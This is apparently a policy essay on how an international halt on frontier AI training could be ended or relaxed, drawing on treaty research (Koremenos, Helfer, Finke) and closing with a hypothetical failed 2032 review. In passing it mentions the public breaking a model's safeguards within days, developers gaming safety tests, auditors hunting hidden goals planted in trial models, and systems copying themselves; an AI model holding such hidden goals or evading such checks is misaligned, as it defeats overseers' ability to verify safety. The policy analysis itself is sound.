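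It is harder to judge what the leaders have given up so far. OpenAI delayed its stock market debut, but Basu reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. Anthropic went ahead with its debut on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei revealed the training delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. A sacrifice that raises a company's value is also weak evidence of sincerity. A better test will come in January, if Anthropic finds that its safety work is unfinished while OpenAI and Google are still training.

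## Exit designs compared

Anthropic set a planned length and a review date for its training delay. Governments negotiating a halt would have to agree on both with rivals they distrust, and also on what happens if the review goes badly. Political scientists and lawyers have studied how earlier treaties dealt with these questions.

### Why governments sign short agreements

Most international agreements have a fixed term, according to *The Continent of International Law* (2016) by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who took a random sample of 234 from the United Nations' treaty collection. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had an end date, even though a government might seem more committed if it signs a treaty without one.

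Koremenos's explanation is that governments often can't predict who will gain most from an agreement. A fixed term limits how long any of them is stuck with a bad deal and lets them bargain again once they know more. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which used export quotas to raise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept the quotas because the quotas would expire. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

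In an AI halt, the United States would be in the position Brazil held in the coffee agreements, and China in that of the African producers. A fixed term would let China accept second place for a few years rather than permanently. Koremenos counts the end of the series of coffee agreements as a success because the problems behind them had been solved. That seems generous, since the quotas collapsed in July 1989 and coffee prices fell by about half within months.

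Koremenos also tested the theory statistically. One team of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's effects were, and another recorded its provisions. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and governments were more likely to give these a fixed term. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that fixed terms also become more common as governments become more risk-averse, and less common as using them becomes more burdensome.

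These results describe governments' choices, so they don't show that fixed terms make cooperation last. Governments choose a fixed term when they expect conditions to change, and those same conditions affect whether the agreement survives. To isolate the effect of the term, researchers would need similar treaties whose terms differed more or less by accident, and such cases are rare.

Renegotiation also depends on what the parties can learn beforehand. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos found that noise, or random variation in results, makes renegotiation less useful, because governments can't easily tell whether a bad result is due to the agreement or to chance. Learning can also end an agreement. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, modelled two parties who know that their agreement favours one of them but not which. Either can leave at any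 time, and does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vaguer terms slow this learning, so the agreement lasts longer.

A vague exit test might therefore help a halt survive for a while, because both governments could hope that it will favour them. But this works only if both start out unsure whom it will favour, and Chinese critics of pacing already seem sure that pacing would favour the United States.

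### How an escape clause can hold an agreement together

An escape clause lets a country suspend its obligations for a time without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner explained in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) why this can make a trade agreement more durable. Governments can't predict when an industry at home will press them hard to raise tariffs. If they can give in temporarily by accepting a penalty agreed in advance, they don't have to break the agreement.

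Suppose a government gains 3 from raising tariffs in an ordinary year, but 12 in a slump. Breaking the agreement costs it 9 in lost future trade, so the first slump ends the agreement. Now let the government pay 5 to raise tariffs for one year. It won't do so in an ordinary year, because it would pay 5 to gain 3. In a slump it pays, comes out 7 ahead instead of the 3 it would net by breaking the agreement, and complies again the next year. Any price between 3 and 9 works in this example. If the price were 2, governments would pay to raise tariffs every year, and if it were 10, they would break the agreement in a slump instead.

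To limit escape, real trade agreements relied less on compensation than on rules about when a country could escape, and other countries could challenge its claim before a tribunal. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of the research by the law professor Helfer, reports that governments used the main escape clause in world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The compensation that was supposed to discourage escape declined until it barely mattered.

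Escape clauses are also a poor fit for frontier training. A government can lower a tariff again after a year, but its researchers would keep what they learned from a forbidden training run. An AI treaty could still use escape clauses for smaller obligations. For example, it could give a government six more months to move its chips into monitored buildings if the government pays for extra inspections.

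### Leaving lawfully

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They were uncommon, affecting about 3.5% of the treaties, but less rare than many lawyers had assumed. Unlike cheating, which governments usually hide, withdrawal must be announced. This gives the other parties time to respond and lets the departing government keep some of its reputation for obeying the law.

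Helfer compares the right to leave a treaty to an insurance policy. Governments may join more readily, and promise more, if they can get out when things go wrong. But if exit is too easy, they may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives their partners less reason to invest in complying. Under an AI halt, a government that expected its rival to leave might keep its best research teams together or refuse to put its chips in monitored storage. The rival could see those precautions as preparations for a race and respond with its own.

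Theorists disagree about which effect is stronger. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a model in which the possibility of exit reduces how much countries should cooperate at the start, though never so much that no country would ever leave. Helfer's insurance argument suggests that exit clauses allow countries to make deeper promises. Both could be right, because an exit clause can persuade a cautious government to join while leading a committed one to cooperate less.

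Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60% had an exit clause. Most clauses required notice, usually of six or twelve months. Notice periods tended to be longer when parties would be tempted to cheat while others complied. When the worry was that a government might later go back on its own promise, treaties more often made members wait several years before they could leave. These figures are a loose guide to an AI halt, because most of the treaties had only two parties and more than half of the security treaties had no exit clause.

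*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises theories which predict that long notice periods for withdrawal discourage sudden opportunism and so encourage countries to join. But negotiators may demand long notice because they already expect trouble, so if treaties with long notice periods failed more often, the notice might not be the cause.

### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

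Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, asks in a July 2026 workshop paper how governments should relax a limit on training computation. Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have signed, that other countries are much less able to build frontier AI, and that nobody can remotely switch off a rival's chips.

Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them specifies a finding that would show its goal had been achieved and end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover how a country can leave before then. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension shortly before that term ended, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

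Finke then judges seven kinds of exit condition by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, even if companies try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means governments can still change their minds. Precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
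|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

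"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

The final recommendation combines several rows. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation set up during that time would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

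The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to research the ozone problem without limiting any chemicals. They agreed on limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. That makes sense when AI moves so quickly, but it would give a government that liked the limits a reason to object to every proposed condition, since doing so would keep the limits in place as long as the others kept renewing the agreement.

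### Do Finke's assumptions hold?

The ranking of conditions depends heavily on the criteria's weights. A rough check is to count low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, though Finke doesn't do this. If all four criteria count equally, a fixed time limit comes first, with 5 points out of 8. If they have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 13 out of 20, and the time limit gets 9. If verifiability moves to the top of that order, the condition that narrowly comes first is an absence of AI incidents, which Finke considers weak evidence of safety.

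Governments that deeply distrust each other might well put verifiability first. Finke puts it third on the assumption that members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which would make them accept more uncertainty about whether a condition had been met. Yet the nuclear powers of the 1960s still argued over a handful of inspections, and in the end banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

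Finke bases the four months' notice on how quickly an outsider could build a frontier data centre. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train again when it opened. But governments take time to discover a building site, argue about it and decide to leave. Members would probably already have data centres of their own, which would make up for some of that delay.

The same notice period looks short if the threat comes from another member. It is shorter than about seven in ten of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, and they found that treaties usually require longer notice when members are tempted to cheat. The temptation to cheat on an AI halt would be extreme. Negotiators could normally require a year's notice, but only four months if inspectors confirmed that a non-member was building the AI that the halt prohibited. The longer period would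 protect members from each other, and the shorter one would keep them from being bound for a full year while a non-member caught up.

The five-year term also may not bind members for the full five years. Helfer points out that arms treaties usually let the departing country decide for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. If an AI treaty did the same, members could count on one another to stay for only four months at a time.

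Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty let any member end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan did so. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a long notice period than for having no exit.

Five years may also be too long for a limit on computation alone. Better algorithms could let someone build a dangerous system within the limit while members were still debating the exit conditions. A five-year term is more plausible if members also restrict research or keep lowering the limit.

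### Why a date can start a race

If AI companies are confident that a halt will end on 1 January, they will want to be ready to resume training that day. They can order chips, build data centres, collect data and plan training runs in advance, and a limit on training doesn't prohibit most of this. Finke points out that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. If the end date is known, every company also knows when to concentrate its lobbying.

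When one company prepares for the end of a halt, its rivals prepare too, because they can't tell whether it is building a data centre to run existing models or to win the race that follows. Construction takes 4 to 12 months, so companies might already be racing to build during the final year of a halt.

A fixed end date causes trouble mainly because being first on that day is an advantage. In the worked example of two rival governments, both kept to the halt until the end because an orderly resumption was certain and valuable. A date for deciding whether to resume is therefore safer than a date on which all limits disappear, and it is safer still if resumption starts so slowly that extra chips are of little use at first.

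### What each design element would fix

| Design element | Cause of erosion it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled public review | Fear that the halt will never end | Deadlock |
| Conditions fixed in advance | Suspicion that the leader will keep changing the test | Developers pass the test without making AI safe |
| Gradual relaxation | Fear of a race at the end | Better algorithms multiply each step |
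| Equal burdens on the leader | Suspicion of freezing rivals | A smaller lead makes racing more tempting |
| Shared benefits and exemptions | Growing drawbacks | Loopholes |
| Compensation | Lobbying and defection by those who lose most | Companies are paid to stay ready to race |
| A public voice | Weakening public support | Governments ignore it |

**A scheduled review** only helps if it can change the pause. The whaling commission promised a review of its moratorium and debated it for decades, but a minority could keep the moratorium in place by doing nothing. The rule for what happens when members disagree may therefore matter more than how often they meet.

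Suppose the United States wants to end a halt and China wants to continue it. If the limits stay until both agree to lift them, China gets its way by refusing to agree. If the limits lapse unless both renew them, the United States gets its way by refusing to renew. Either way, one side has no reason to bargain. A compromise default might double the training limit once and require the governments to meet again a year later. Neither government would get what it wanted by refusing to negotiate, but the limit would rise without anyone having shown that this was safe.

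**Conditions fixed in advance** stop the leader from inventing new objections each year. But companies would have billions of dollars at stake in a test, and would try to pass it whether or not their systems were safe. Finke describes a test of defences against people trying to get harmful answers from an AI model. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody broke the defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

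Opponents of resumption can also game the tests for ending a halt. If a halt could end only after a year without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an incident. It would be safer to set the procedure for changing the tests in advance and leave the tests open to improvement. For example, members could require both an independent panel and the two leading governments to approve a change, and apply it only from the following review, so that nobody could rewrite a test just because the results were inconvenient.

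**Gradual relaxation** has a good precedent in the graded safety rules that biologists agreed on after Asilomar. For AI, members could raise the limit in small steps and check the results after each one. Doubling the limit every six months would raise it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three years. A company that had stockpiled chips could at first use only a few of them for its largest run.

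Those steps are larger than they look if algorithms are also improving. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that quadruples each year lets effective computation grow 12-fold annually. To keep that growth to fourfold, members could raise the limit by only a third each year. They would also need to be able to stop between steps, since they couldn't undo what developers had already learned.

**Equal burdens** would require more than a common limit, because the United States would enter a halt with more chips and better models. The United States could put its largest data centres under inspection first, or relax its export controls as China accepted more monitoring. This would address the kind of complaint Japan made about its fixed naval ratio. But it might also make a halt more fragile. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up too quickly for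 the agreement to hold. The United States might do better to share benefits and decisions with China than to give it more chips.

**Shared benefits and exemptions** would reduce what people give up. Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI in use and suggest offering member countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Other members could withdraw that access from a country that cheated, punishing it without starting a race. But exemptions could become loopholes, as Japan's research permits did for whaling. An exemption for "medical AI" would be hard to police because a model trained on biology may have many other capabilities. Inspectors could more easily check an exemption limited to a set amount of computation and a published list of data.

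**Compensation** for researchers could be cheap. Paying 20,000 frontier researchers (a number within Scher and colleagues' estimated range) $500,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, about what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Governments could make the payments conditional on open work in safety or medicine, which would also make it harder to staff a secret project. Compensating investors would cost far more and would reward the companies that had raced hardest. It could also backfire if a company used the money to keep a frontier team and its data centres ready for the end of the halt.

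### Could a citizens' assembly set the pace?

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed using this method for AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applied it to pacing AI in September 2026.

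Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. In their view, companies and governments need assurance more than punishment, and assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators who are hired by AI companies and use those companies' risk thresholds couldn't reassure a rival government. They propose a global assembly independent of companies and governments.

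An assembly would take time to organise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026), an essay published a month earlier, the process has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and correct the draft with one another online.
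3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the draft.

The first two stages have small precedents, though neither required participants to decide anything that a powerful government opposed. Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on the principles. Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together online in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

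Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity, that AI models may narrow the range of values in people's answers, and that the result wouldn't be legally binding. Its force would resemble that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and often violate. Landemore suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies, but governments would have to agree to withhold them.

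A halt would also need answers to technical questions. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post by a supporter of such assemblies, suggests that they are good at setting values and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding to an emergency. They could still set limits on emergency powers in advance.

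Under that division of work, an assembly could decide how much risk people would accept in return for new medicines, and experts could judge whether a system met that standard. After each review, the assembly could check whether officials had followed the agreed procedure. This might help a halt keep its legitimacy, especially in countries where voters trust neither party on AI. The assembly seems less likely to be trusted by both Washington and Beijing to confirm that the other is complying. Its members would depend on inspectors for information, and American officials might doubt that Chinese participants could speak freely. The assembly would be more useful for maintaining public support than for deterring a secret training run.

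### The case for no exit

Some supporters of a halt would reject all of these designs. If superintelligence can't be controlled, an exit condition rewards companies for convincing people that it can be. Companies would keep teams and data centres ready, and spend years arguing that the condition was nearly met. With no exit, they would have no deadline to prepare for or test to game, and they would have a stronger reason to move their money and staff into other kinds of AI.

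The other evidence offers some support for an openly permanent pause. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere has lasted for more than sixty years without an end date. In the Italian lockdown study, a longer wait did most harm when it surprised people, so governments might cause less disappointment by honestly saying "never" than by promising an end "soon" and repeatedly postponing it.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can end any treaty, even one without an exit clause, if they all agree. A single member usually can't withdraw from such a treaty on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles of the convention that cover ending or leaving a treaty when it lacks suitable rules of its own.

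A further exception covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might apply if a country outside an AI treaty came close to overtaking the treaty's members. That seems doubtful, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee this one.

Legal barriers might not stop a determined government from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and several communist countries left UN agencies in the 1950s. Helfer found that they all returned within a few years and that the organisations treated them as if they had merely been absent. But a country that left an AI halt for two years might develop superintelligence before it returned.

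The greatest difficulty with having no exit is getting rivals to join. A government that can't be sure whether AI will be dangerous in ten years has good reason to avoid a promise that lasts fifty. Having no exit makes most sense for a narrow ban on systems that nearly everyone considers too dangerous, combined with a temporary, reviewable limit on everything else. Finke sees promise in bans based on capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help. Such a ban would not need to be relaxed if it captured the danger accurately, but researchers don't yet have tests reliable enough to define it.

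### A five-year halt that fails its review

Suppose that a halt based on Finke's design begins in January 2028. The United States, China and the other members ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and create a body to draft exit conditions. In 2030 they accept its four proposals:

- Inspectors account for 95% of known AI chips.
- Every member publishes a plan for mass unemployment.
- A leading model's safeguards withstand six months of attacks by the public.
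- Auditors identify the hidden goals that testers have planted in at least nine out of ten trial models.

The body publishes its review in January 2032, a year before the term ends. Inspectors have accounted for 96% of the chips, and every member has published its plan. But the public broke the safeguards in the third week, and auditors identified the hidden goals in only seven of the ten models, up from four a year earlier.

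Finke's recommendation covers the case where members can't agree on the conditions, but not the case where they agree and then fail to meet them.

If the halt ends on schedule, companies have a year to prepare. American developers begin building data centres in the spring, Chinese officials see the construction in satellite images, and Chinese developers do the same. Both governments say they would prefer an extension, but each suspects the other of planning to refuse at the last moment. One may start training early to avoid being second. Developers will also begin the race with five years of improvements to their algorithms.

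If the limits stay until all four conditions are met, there is no deadline to race towards, but the halt becomes open-ended. American companies point out that the auditors' score may never rise from seven to nine, and ask why Chinese auditors should have a say in it. Any member can still leave with four months' notice by declaring the delay an extraordinary event.

Members could have avoided both outcomes by agreeing in 2028 what would happen if a review failed. Suppose they had agreed to keep the limit unchanged for up to two more years, with a new review each year, and then to double it once a year unless they agreed otherwise. Suppose they had also agreed to ban new data centres larger than the next step required. In 2032 American companies would have known that the largest run allowed in 2035 would be 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, too small to justify a gigawatt data centre. China would have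 had two more years of safety research, and neither government could have gained much by refusing to negotiate.

A serious drawback of that arrangement is that the limit would begin to rise even if auditors were still identifying only seven out of ten hidden goals in 2035. Members who thought this too dangerous would have to persuade the others to sign a new agreement before the increase began.
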